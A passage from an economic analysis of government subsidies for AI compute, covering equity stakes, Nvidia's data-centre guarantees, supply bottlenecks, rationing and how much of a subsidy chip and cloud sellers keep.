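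On 18 November Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, who had received Lehane's letter. She put OpenAI's loss for the first half of 2025 at $13.5 billion and suggested that the company might be trying to become too important to fail (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked whether officials planned to support it and how taxpayers would share in any gains. Warren was right that OpenAI wanted the tax credit for data centres, but she also accused it of seeking loan guarantees for them, which Lehane had requested only for manufacturers. In a separate letter to OpenAI, she asked when it would seek or accept government money.

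In August 2026, OpenAI got a guarantee for a data-centre campus from another company, Nvidia. By November, OpenAI was also offering its own guarantees. According to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils framework for computing campuses in the US*, it promised to cover its campuses' electricity and infrastructure costs and to provide financial guarantees in case it cancelled or reduced a project. Such a promise protects other electricity customers from paying for power lines that OpenAI no longer needs, as long as OpenAI can pay.

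### Taking shares instead

If the government buys shares, it can make money when a company succeeds. The table compares three ways of supporting the same $1 billion project, which again has a 25% chance of failure. It assumes that the government pays $1 billion for shares that will be worth $2 billion if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that it pays $250 million in interest to borrow the $1 billion.

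| Form of support | Result if the project succeeds | Result if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% tax credit | −$350m | −$350m | −$350m |
| Guarantee without a fee | $0 | −$600m | −$150m |
| Shares | +$750m | −$1,250m | +$250m |

The shares look best on average, returning about 8% a year, but they also carry the largest possible loss. Private investors might consider that return too little for the risk. If they would have bought the shares on the same terms, the government's investment has not helped the company do anything new.

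An equity stake suits a young developer better than a loan in one respect, because the developer does not have to make repayments before it has revenue. India combined the two approaches when it gave the start-up Sarvam a compute subsidy convertible into shares.

The most successful American example so far is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. The government took about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion in August 2025, and by April 2026 the shares were worth about $36 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's NVIDIA Stake Idea Puts His Estimated $6M-$71M Stock Holdings in Focus*. The money came from grants and an existing secure-chip programme, and $5.7 billion of it was in grants Intel had already been awarded. For that $5.7 billion, the public got a share of the gains without giving Intel more than it had been promised.

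One successful investment is weak evidence of how well officials choose companies. The government now holds stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, but Intel accounts for most of the roughly $10 billion the government had committed by February 2026. The government's overall return therefore depends mainly on Intel's share price.

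Several proposals in 2026 would have given the government shares in AI developers without providing them with capital. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials discussed a plan with Altman for OpenAI to donate shares to a fund that would pay dividends to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. By July OpenAI had reportedly suggested giving the government 5%, which would have been worth $25 billion at its late-2025 valuation of $500 billion. A donation like this is closer to a voluntary tax than a subsidy, unless the company expects something in return. *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (Hof, 2026) notes that some critics called the offer a bribe for favourable treatment.

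In late November President Trump said he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia too. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, objected that the company did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Nvidia made almost $60 billion in profit in one quarter of 2026, so a lack of capital is not holding it back.

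Owning shares also creates a conflict of interest for a government that regulates the same company. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told CBS News that the government could favour companies it partly owned over their competitors. In AI, the conflict could also affect safety. Suppose the government owns 5% of a developer worth $500 billion and is considering delaying the release of a dangerous model. If the delay would reduce the company's value by 10%, it would cost the government $2.5 billion. An independent fund could hold the shares so that the developer's regulators do not manage them, but the Treasury would still lose the money.

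Canada faces a smaller version of this problem with its planned investment in the developer Cohere. Unlike a compute refund, an investment can give the public a share of any profits. But if Cohere runs short of money, ministers may find it hard to refuse more, because the government would lose its investment if the company failed. They could reduce that pressure by agreeing in advance to invest only alongside private investors and on the same terms.

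### Credit from the company that sells the chips

Nvidia has become a major source of credit for the AI industry. It helps selected cloud companies obtain finance, sells them chips and, under certain conditions, takes a share of what they earn from renting out those chips. It has also promised to pay some customers' data-centre rents if they default, and has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, according to Fortune (2026).

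Nvidia's largest guarantee supports a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. In July Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of $250 billion and another $350 billion of finance for chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). By August it had reduced the guarantee to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). The final agreement limits the guarantee to $105 billion for 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. It takes effect in stages, beginning in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

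This guarantee covers land, power and buildings, which last much longer than chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, called all three "a great asset for anyone to hold" (Observer, *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing*, 2026). A government that wanted to guarantee AI infrastructure could reasonably start with the same assets.

But a government should not treat Nvidia's guarantee as proof that the borrower is sound. Nvidia expects each generation of chips at the Ohio campus to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. About 75% of its revenue is currently gross profit, before research and other operating costs, so at that rate one generation would earn it a gross profit of at least $112 billion, more than the most it could lose on the guarantee. In effect, Nvidia is giving a discount without lowering the price of its chips. A bank would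 earn only interest and fees, so it could sensibly refuse a risk that Nvidia accepts.

The discount could prove expensive if demand for AI falls, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips just as more of its customers failed to pay their rent. By late October 2026 it had guaranteed up to $118 billion, about twice the cash and marketable debt securities it held in July. It had not yet had to pay anything, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), and it would owe the full amount only if every guarantee came into force and the customers then defaulted with nothing recovered. Still, Kress told investors in November that Nvidia would be more selective about which companies it helped. Small cloud companies may therefore lose this source of credit when other lenders are also becoming more cautious.

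Customers also give up some freedom in return. With limited exceptions, the Ohio campus can use only Nvidia's hardware, so OpenAI could not easily switch to a competitor's cheaper chips there. A public guarantee could let the developer choose its supplier, although much of the borrowed money would probably still go to Nvidia.

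## How far does the concentrated supply of compute limit a subsidy?

A compute subsidy adds to the world's computing capacity only if it leads someone to build more. Building more capacity takes years, and only a few companies can do it at most stages of the supply chain. In the short run, the subsidy therefore mostly changes who uses existing chips.

That may be enough for a small programme. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Canada's entire C$1 billion refund budget is less than one day of those sales. The world has plenty of chips for the companies Canada supports, and their difficulty is finding a provider that will rent to a small customer when larger ones want the same machines.

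### From the cloud to the power grid

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Among the next largest providers, Oracle had 4%, SpaceX 3% and CoreWeave 2%, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

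These shares are only a rough guide to AI, which makes up about a third of the spending. Based on who owns the chips, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller buyers may since have gained ground. Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) reports that over the following year, Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies rose by 71%, while its sales to specialised AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses almost tripled to $47.5 billion.

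Chip design is more concentrated than cloud services. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia about 66% of the AI computing capacity shipped in the last quarter of 2025 and Google about 22%, with AMD, Amazon and Huawei sharing the rest. Capacity is measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which uses the same measure, real performance can differ from the specification, and most of the report's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Nvidia's lead is too large for such errors to matter much. Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips but still run Nvidia's newest systems in their clouds.

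Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their own accelerators but depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture nearly all their leading ones. Another step, advanced packaging, joins each processor to its memory. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, named wafers and packaging among the critical components whose supply the company is trying to expand, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Nvidia has packaging agreements with several firms, so it has more choice of supplier for packaging than for fabrication.

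High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips so that data reaches the processor faster. SK Hynix had 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21% each, according to CNA's *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029* (2026). The ranking may change, because Samsung was the first to get the latest generation validated while SK Hynix ran into delays, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). But a buyer would still face the same three sellers. China's CXMT has 9% of the market for DRAM, the wider class of memory that includes HBM, and analysts quoted in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) expect its share to fall.

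Memory supply also responds slowly to demand. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026), but manufacturers shipped only about 4% more units than in the previous quarter. Most of the extra revenue came from higher prices.

Electricity comes from local suppliers, so how scarce it is depends on the site. The AI chips that Epoch AI had counted by January 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips alone.

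The next table shows how long it takes to add capacity. The memory dates come from Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026), and the ranges for data centres and power lines from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025).

| What someone has to build | Usual time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 2–3 years | – |
| Chip factory | 2–3 years, and longer to reach full output | TSMC in Arizona: work began in 2021, volume production in late 2024 |
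| Memory packaging plant | About 2–3 years | SK Hynix in Cheongju, South Korea: April 2026 to the end of 2027, as planned |
| Memory wafer capacity | 4–5 years | Samsung's next plant in Pyeongtaek, South Korea: expected by 2028 |
| Long-distance power line | 4–8 years in rich countries | – |

A data centre needs all of these things, so money spent on one achieves little while another is short. Designing a new chip also takes time. Nvidia introduced a version of its Rubin chip for scientific simulations in November 2026 and expects it to be available in 2028.

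### Why a voucher does not move its holder up the queue

When demand exceeds a seller's supply, the seller can raise the price until some customers stop buying. It can also hold the price and choose which customers to supply, which economists call rationing.

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips and has already leased 9,000 of them on three-year contracts. It offers the other 1,000 at $4 an hour, but customers want 1,500 at that price. A bank will lend the company more against a long contract than a short one, so it gives the chips to customers that will sign for three years. A start-up with a one-year voucher can afford $4 an hour, but so can the other customers waiting, and the voucher doesn't give it priority over them.

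If the company instead raised the price until demand fell to 1,000 chips, the voucher would help the start-up outbid another customer, who would go without. The number of chips in use would still be 10,000.

For most of 2026 the market looked much like this example. *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (IT Masters Mag, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were using new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it. *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison* (Qian, 2026) reports that Google Cloud had signed contracts worth $560.8 billion by the end of September and expected to turn more than 55% of that into revenue within two years. That averages at least $38 billion a quarter, against current revenue of $30.7 billion, so existing contracts alone would require it to grow. Google was even buying computing power from other companies to serve its customers.

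Suppliers further up the chain also sell their output in advance. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Nvidia's commitments for supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because it was securing memory. A small cloud company that wants to expand has to compete with buyers of that size.

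Rents rose accordingly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January by 160% for Nvidia's H200 chip, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100. The figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used prices collected by Ornn Data. Kress said that some customers had renewed multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips at up to twice the original rate. Nvidia benefits if lenders believe that its old chips hold their value, but Ornn's prices also show H100 rents rising.

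### The sudden surplus of November 2026

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* then described a sudden oversupply, and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* gives some of the details. An executive at one inference company said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% in a few weeks. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of those attending wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. The on-demand hourly price of a B200 fell less, by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

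American export controls may explain part of the change. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had been renting them in Southeast Asia. New US rules gave cloud providers 90 days to obtain licences by showing that they did not serve restricted customers. Operators there began to sell installed chips or offer the capacity to Western customers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026). If the controls are the main cause, the surplus should shrink once Western customers have bought or rented the chips, but it could last longer if demand for AI is also weakening. Most capacity is traded under private contracts, so the published prices cover only a small part of the market.

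A voucher works much better when compute is in surplus, because providers are looking for customers and a start-up can rent machines that would otherwise stand idle. But a government cannot count on a surplus. Canada took more than nine months after applications closed to announce its first awards, long enough for the rental market to go from shortage to surplus or back again. It would help to let recipients choose when to spend the money and sign contracts longer than a year when capacity is scarce.

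### Providers that compete with their customers

Some cloud companies have reasons other than price to prefer one customer to another. Google and SpaceX rent computing power to Anthropic while developing competing models, Gemini and Grok. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI. When chips are scarce, a cloud company could serve its own researchers or the developer it partly owns before a start-up with a competing product. It could also learn a good deal about a competitor's plans from the capacity that competitor orders.

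Cloud providers that also develop AI profit from renting compute to competitors, which weakens their incentive to withhold it. At the end of 2025 Google held more AI compute than any other company, according to Epoch AI, but a large part of it was unavailable to its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rented it out or used it elsewhere. A large customer like Anthropic can also protect itself by dividing its orders among several providers. A start-up with a C$2 million budget has less protection, because losing its business would matter little to any provider.

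In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agreements required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain compute, make switching providers more expensive and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

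Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The authority partly blamed the fees that providers charge for moving data out and the technical differences between clouds. It recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for both companies. The European Commission opened investigations of both companies' cloud businesses that November.

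Lower switching costs would help a voucher holder move to a provider with a better offer, but only if that provider has spare chips.

### Securing capacity for small developers

A government that owns the machines can decide who uses them. Britain announced the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in September 2023 and opened it in July 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips and a budget of £225 million. Researchers who receive time on it do not have to compete with Anthropic for a contract. But the government had to buy the chips from the same supplier as everyone else, and Nvidia was already selling the next generation by the time the machine opened. A public machine also has a fixed size, so researchers may still have to wait to use it.

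Governments could reserve private capacity instead of building their own, and divide it among small developers. Suppose a government reserves 1,000 chips for three years at $4 an hour each, which costs about $105 million. If rents double, it has saved its developers another $105 million. If rents fall by 30% soon after it signs, it could have had the same chips for about $74 million by waiting. Reselling the contract would not recover the difference, because other holders would be trying to sell at the same time, as they were in November 2026. The government also pays for idle hours, so if developers use only half of what it reserved, each hour they use costs $8. India's unused GPUs suggest that this is a real risk.

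Joint purchasing is meant to give small buyers the bargaining power of a large one. India's bidding rounds gave them that power with cloud companies, but probably had little effect on Nvidia. Even if all of the programme's roughly 45,000 GPUs were as powerful as an H100, their total capacity would equal only about a day and a half of Nvidia's shipments at the end of 2025.

A government can also attach conditions to something a supplier wants. A state that exempts a data centre from sales tax could require its owner to rent 2% of the capacity to small developers at the price its largest customers pay. The state would have to define the capacity carefully, or the owner could offer its oldest chips. If the condition were too expensive, the owner could build in a neighbouring state without the rule.

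Conditions on Nvidia itself are harder to enforce. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that it continued to supply accelerators to Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. American export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips there. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in connection with the purchase, without giving details. The finding could not get Chinese customers the chips that the United States had barred Nvidia from selling them.

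### Paying for new supply

Governments sometimes support rival chip designers to weaken Nvidia's position. Google has shown that a rival can succeed, but it used its own money, and its first customer was its own services. It now supplies its chips through Oracle and Crux AI as well as its own cloud.

Start-ups face a much harder task. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 264 citations in research papers of chips from Groq, the most-cited start-up designer, and 9,823 of Nvidia's H100 and H200. Developers have written much of their software for Nvidia's chips, and a start-up has to offer savings large enough to justify rewriting it. A successful start-up may also not stay independent. Air Street Press says Nvidia acquired Groq in December 2025. Groq described the deal as a non-exclusive licence to its technology, but its founder and other senior staff moved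 to Nvidia. A government that funded a similar start-up could require repayment if a dominant competitor bought the company or hired away its leaders.

Even an independent rival to Nvidia would probably need TSMC's factories and memory from the same three suppliers. If those manufacturers are at capacity, each chip the rival makes takes the place of someone else's. Competition could then reduce Nvidia's profit margin and lower what developers pay, but it would not give them much more compute until the manufacturers expanded.

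Subsidies for factories address that shortage directly but slowly. In December 2024 the US government finalised $458 million in grants and up to $500 million in loans for SK Hynix to build an HBM plant in Indiana. The company broke ground in August 2026 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2029, almost five years after the award. By then, AI developers that were short of compute in 2024 will have found it elsewhere or gone out of business.

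The plant will also remove only one bottleneck. It will package memory wafers that SK Hynix makes in South Korea, according to 황 (2026), in *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지⋯美 추가 투자도 열려 있어*, so its output depends on Korean factories having wafers to spare. TSMC's Arizona factory had the opposite problem when it produced the first American-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, because the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

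It is also doubtful that the American grant for SK Hynix's Indiana plant will add much to the world's packaging capacity. The company's revenue reached 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, so the grant equals little more than half a day of sales. The grant was larger relative to sales when the two sides agreed it, before memory prices soared, but a company with buyers waiting would probably have built the capacity somewhere. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told reporters that he would consider further investment wherever he could get enough water, power, skilled staff and subsidies, which suggests that subsidies affect where the company builds more than whether it builds. The US government may think it worth paying to have the plant on American soil, in case war or a trade dispute cuts off Asian supplies, but an AI developer elsewhere would gain very little from that location.

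### Why a domestic cloud may still mean Nvidia

Canada's higher refund rate steers customers towards Canadian-owned clouds. But those clouds still have to buy their chips, and Canada has no large accelerator designer.

If the Toronto company's Canadian-owned provider spends 60% of its revenue on Nvidia equipment, C$570,000 of the company's C$950,000 bill for eligible compute goes to Nvidia. About C$426,000 of that is gross profit at Nvidia's current margin. The provider has C$380,000 left for electricity, buildings, staff, interest and its own profit. If the company had rented Google's chips from Google's cloud, Nvidia would have received nothing for the chips. The higher Canadian rate could therefore increase Nvidia's share of the money, because large American clouds have their own chips and small domestic ones rarely do.

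Small clouds also have little bargaining power. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the listed price of one Nvidia workstation chip has risen from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000. CloudPe, an Indian cloud company, says it bought much of its equipment before prices rose but still expects GPU rents in India to increase by 15–20% over the next 12 to 18 months. A domestic provider that starts buying now, in response to a new subsidy, will have no equipment bought at the earlier prices.

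A rule like Canada's can still keep data and machines under domestic control, and some of the money stays with local staff and power companies. It does much less to reduce dependence on a foreign chip designer. A government that wants to reduce that dependence could pay the higher rate for any competing chip that does the work, whoever owns the data centre. Much of the money might then go to Google.

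## How much of a subsidy do the sellers of compute keep?

When a government pays part of developers' compute bills, developers want more compute, and the companies that sell it may raise their prices. If they do, they keep some of the subsidy. Economists call the division of the benefit between developers and sellers the incidence of the subsidy. The share that reaches developers as a lower net price is the pass-through.

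### Many competing sellers

Suppose an hour on a chip costs $4, and the government pays 40 cents towards every hour developers rent. If the price stayed at $4, developers would pay $3.60 and want more hours. Competing sellers will supply more only at a higher price, so the price rises until they offer as many hours as developers want.

Call the elasticity of supply S and the elasticity of demand D, ignoring its minus sign. The subsidy is worth 10% of the price. If the sellers' price rises by x%, they supply Sx% more hours. The developers' net price falls by (10 − x)%, so they want D(10 − x)% more. The market balances when

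Sx = D(10 − x), or x = 10 × D / (S + D)

Sellers therefore keep D / (S + D) of the subsidy, and developers get the rest:

buyers' share = S / (S + D)

The formula is exact only for a very small subsidy, but it is close enough at 10%. The side that responds less to price gets more of the money. If D is 1, the 40 cents divides like this:

| Supply elasticity | Developers save per hour | Sellers gain per hour | Extra hours | Public cost per extra hour |
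|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.7 cents (17%) | 33.3 cents | 1.7% | about $24 |
| 1 | 20 cents (50%) | 20 cents | 5% | about $8.40 |
| 10 | 36.4 cents (91%) | 3.6 cents | 9.1% | about $4.80 |

The figures in the last column are high because the government also pays 40 cents on every hour that developers would have rented anyway. In the first row, it spends $24 for each additional hour of compute, which costs $4 an hour.

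Developers don't keep more of the subsidy by receiving it directly. If the government paid the 40 cents to the cloud companies instead, and the supply elasticity was 0.2, competition would push the price down by 6.7 cents, and developers would pay the same net price as if they had received the money themselves.

The supply elasticity depends on how long sellers have to respond. Since a chip factory takes two to three years to build, supply may barely respond in the first year but respond strongly by the fifth. The effect of a permanent subsidy could therefore match the first row of the table initially and be close to the last row later. Sellers would keep most of a one-year subsidy, because it would end before the new factories opened.

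### One small country or many governments

Developers who receive the subsidy keep more of it if they are only a few of the world's developers. Suppose developers worldwide rent a billion hours at $4, and one country offers the 40-cent subsidy to its developers, who rent 10 million of those hours. With a supply elasticity of 0.2, the world price rises by only a third of a cent, so the country's developers keep more than 99% of the subsidy.

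Sellers still gain about $3.3 million, a third of a cent on each of a billion hours. That is 83% of the roughly $4 million the government spends, the same proportion as when every developer was subsidised. Developers in other countries now pay for this gain through slightly higher prices. The country's own developers rent about a million more hours, but developers elsewhere rent about 825,000 fewer, so the worldwide total rises by only about 170,000 hours.

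A government that cares only about its own developers can ignore this, but those developers keep less of the subsidy as other countries copy it. Developers in the subsidising countries keep 79% if those countries make up a quarter of world demand, 58% if they make up half, and 17% if every country offers the same subsidy. This could happen even if each country's programme were too small on its own to affect the price.

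Canada's refunds are small enough to fit the first case, at least for chips, since the whole budget is less than a day of Nvidia's data-centre sales. But the higher refund rate applies only to Canadian-owned clouds, where there could be enough subsidised customers to push up prices.

The tax credit that OpenAI requested for American data centres would increase world demand much more than a Canadian refund would, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and the credit would be for all of them.

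### A seller that sets its own price

Competing sellers accept the market price, but a dominant company can set its own. Suppose one company rents out chips, and each hour costs it $1 to supply. Developers want 300 million hours at $4 an hour, and demand falls linearly by 10 million hours for every 10 cents added to the price. The company makes its largest possible profit, $900 million, by charging $4.

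Now the government pays 20 cents towards each hour. If the company keeps its price at $4, it rents out 320 million hours and earns $960 million. At $4.10 it rents out 310 million and earns $961 million. At $4.20 its earnings fall back to $960 million. It therefore charges $4.10, and developers pay $3.90 after the subsidy. Developers get half of the subsidy, as they always do with straight-line demand and a constant cost per hour.

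Weyl and Fabinger (2013) show in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* how much this result depends on the shape of demand. If a 1% price increase instead reduced demand by about 1.33% at every price, the company would again start at $4, but a small price cut would now attract many more customers. The company's best response to the subsidy would be to cut its price as well, so developers would save more than the government pays.

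It also matters whether the government pays a fixed amount per hour or refunds a percentage of the bill. A 5% refund on a $4 price is worth the same 20 cents, but the government then pays 5% of any price increase too. The company loses fewer customers when it raises its price, so it raises it further. The table shows how much less developers pay per hour:

| Demand | Fixed payment of 20 cents | Refund of 5% |
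|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Same percentage response at every price | 80 cents | 20 cents |

The range is so wide that a seller's market share is a poor guide to how much of a subsidy it will keep. But in both rows, a fixed payment helps developers four times as much as a percentage refund. The gap is this large because the company's cost is a quarter of its price, which gives it a gross margin of 75%, about the same as Nvidia's current margin.

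With straight-line demand and a 50% refund for every customer, the company would raise its price to $7.50. Developers would pay $3.75, only 25 cents less than before, and the government would pay the other $3.75. Canada's 89 recipients are too few to make a large cloud company change its general prices. A national scheme that refunded half of everyone's bill would be much more likely to cause such a price rise.

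Developers keep more of the subsidy when there are a few sellers instead of one. If three identical companies each decided how much to supply, and demand still followed a straight line, developers would get 75% of a fixed payment. A chain of dominant sellers reduces the developers' share. If one company designs the chips and another rents them out, each adding its own margin, the designer gains half of the subsidy and the cloud company a quarter, which leaves a quarter for the developer.

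These examples all assume that sellers can supply more at the same cost. When every chip is already in use, sellers that do not ration their capacity can raise the price by the full amount of the subsidy without losing any business.

### What happened to the price of equipment

The best evidence on who gains from such subsidies comes from tax breaks for ordinary business equipment. The United States offered an investment tax credit on and off until 1986 and changed the rate several times. Goolsbee (1997), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, examined how these changes affected equipment prices and found that a 10% credit raised them by 3.5% to 7%, so sellers kept between about a third and two-thirds of the money. The increase lasted several years, and wages in the industries that made the equipment also rose, much as scientists' pay did in his other study.

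Prices rose most for equipment that had long order backlogs, little competition from imports, or many buyers who could use the credit. Goolsbee estimated a short-run supply elasticity of around 1. If the elasticity of demand is also 1, the formula above implies that sellers keep about half of the subsidy, which is consistent with the price increases he found.

Several economists have challenged these results. Whelan (2000), in *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices*, pointed out that tax incentives tended to change at the same time as equipment makers' own costs. If steel becomes more expensive in the year a credit begins, tractor prices may rise for that reason rather than because of the credit. Once Whelan allowed for the cost of manufacturers' inputs, he found no link between tax incentives and equipment prices.

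Hassett and Hubbard (1998), in *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?*, reanalysed Goolsbee's data on 22 kinds of equipment, including tractors, aircraft and computers. They reproduced his result when they compared the levels of prices and the tax incentive, but the effect disappeared when they compared year-to-year changes. Two series that each drift in one direction for years can appear related even when neither affects the other, and comparing year-to-year changes is a common check for this.

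They also doubted that a 10% American credit could raise prices by 7%. The United States accounted for about 21% of world investment, and they estimated that the credit would raise American investment by about 6%. That would add little more than 1% to world demand, which seems too little to raise prices that much.

Hassett and Hubbard's international evidence covers 12 countries between 1971 and 1992. Equipment prices in these countries moved almost one for one when converted into a common currency. The United States was an exception, possibly because its statisticians adjusted prices for improvements in computers. They also found no sign that a country's tax incentives affected the prices its companies paid. This supports the small-country case, but it does not show what would happen if every country subsidised equipment at once. If all buyers share one world market, a worldwide subsidy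 could raise prices by the same amount everywhere, and comparing countries would not reveal the increase.

House and Shapiro (2008), in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, studied the first round of bonus depreciation, the early deduction that Zwick and Mahon also studied. That round helped some kinds of equipment more than others, and Congress had announced that it would end after 2004. House and Shapiro found that companies invested much more in the kinds that gained most. They estimated a supply elasticity of between 6 and 14, far above Goolsbee's figure.

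House and Shapiro saw no clear change in prices, but their data were too noisy to rule out either no price increase or an increase equal to the whole subsidy. The tax break was worth at most 5% of the price of any equipment, while the errors in predicting prices were typically 10% to 20%. They also suggested that their results might differ from Goolsbee's because the earlier credit had covered a broad range of equipment, whereas bonus depreciation mainly helped a narrow part of it.

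In their theory, a temporary subsidy can raise the price of long-lasting equipment by nearly the whole subsidy, even when supply responds strongly, because many companies that planned to buy next year buy this year instead, before the subsidy ends. If the supply elasticity is 10 and the subsidy lasts a year, the price of equipment that loses 2% of its value annually rises by 95% of the subsidy in their model. For equipment that loses 25% of its value annually, as chips roughly do, the price rises by 67% of the subsidy. The simple formula, with a demand elasticity of 1, gives only 9%.

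Sellers may not collect all of that increase, because the model's price includes the buyer's own trouble installing so much equipment at once. The model applies to developers and cloud companies that buy chips. But a developer that rents compute can't store this year's hours for next year, although it can bring forward a training run.

House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017), in *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, used data from 1959 to 2009, while Goolsbee's covered 1962 to 1988. They found that a subsidy worth one percentage point raised companies' equipment purchases by 1.8% to 2%, with little or no effect on prices. They reproduced Goolsbee's result with his original figures, but it disappeared once they added the later years and used revised data.

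American production rose by only about 1.1%, and imports supplied much of the rest. Imports grew from under 5% of American equipment investment in 1967 to more than half in 2015, so buyers could increasingly turn to foreign factories when American ones were busy. Consistent with this, subsidies did seem to raise the prices of buildings, which cannot be imported, although the estimates varied widely.

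The later studies are therefore more convincing than Goolsbee's for most equipment. They show that buyers usually kept most of the subsidy, and explain why.

### Which market do accelerators resemble?

Accelerators in 2026 look more like the equipment for which Goolsbee found the largest price increases. Order backlogs are long, and memory makers have responded to the extra demand mostly by raising prices rather than shipping more.

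Imports cannot relieve the shortage as they did for tractors or machine tools. When American factories were full, an American company could order a machine tool from Germany or Japan. Developers have no other country to import from if TSMC and the three memory makers are full.

Goolsbee's remaining condition was that many buyers could use the subsidy. Existing compute programmes are too small to meet that condition, but a tax credit for every American data centre would meet it.

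If governments introduced a subsidy that broad while the factories were at full capacity, sellers would probably keep more than half of it for the first two or three years. This is a judgement based on similar cases, not a measurement. House and colleagues left computers out of their price estimates because technical progress changes computer prices so much. Hassett and Hubbard's estimates for computers, which used Goolsbee's data, were too imprecise to support any conclusion.

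During a surplus like the one in November 2026, the supply of rented compute responds strongly to price, so developers keep most of a subsidy for renting. The supply of new chips may still be tight, because cloud companies order them far ahead. A voucher for renting compute could then be good value in the same month that a tax credit for buying chips was poor value.

The evidence on buildings is relevant to a data centre's land, construction and electrical work, because these come from local suppliers. If a region has few electricians who can wire a data centre, a generous local subsidy may raise their pay before it adds any capacity.

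### A model of the AI supply chain

Even if a subsidy reaches the company that buys the compute, that company's customers may not gain enough to justify the cost. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study this in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, using an economic model of one AI developer, two firms that build products on its AI model, and the consumers who buy them. The developer could be OpenAI, and the two firms Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which sell competing legal assistants based on OpenAI's models.

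Each firm improves its product by fine-tuning the developer's model, which means training it further on specialised data. The developer first sets two prices, one for fine-tuning and one for each use of the finished model. The firms then decide how much data to prepare and use. After seeing the quality of each other's products, they set their prices, and consumers then decide what to buy.

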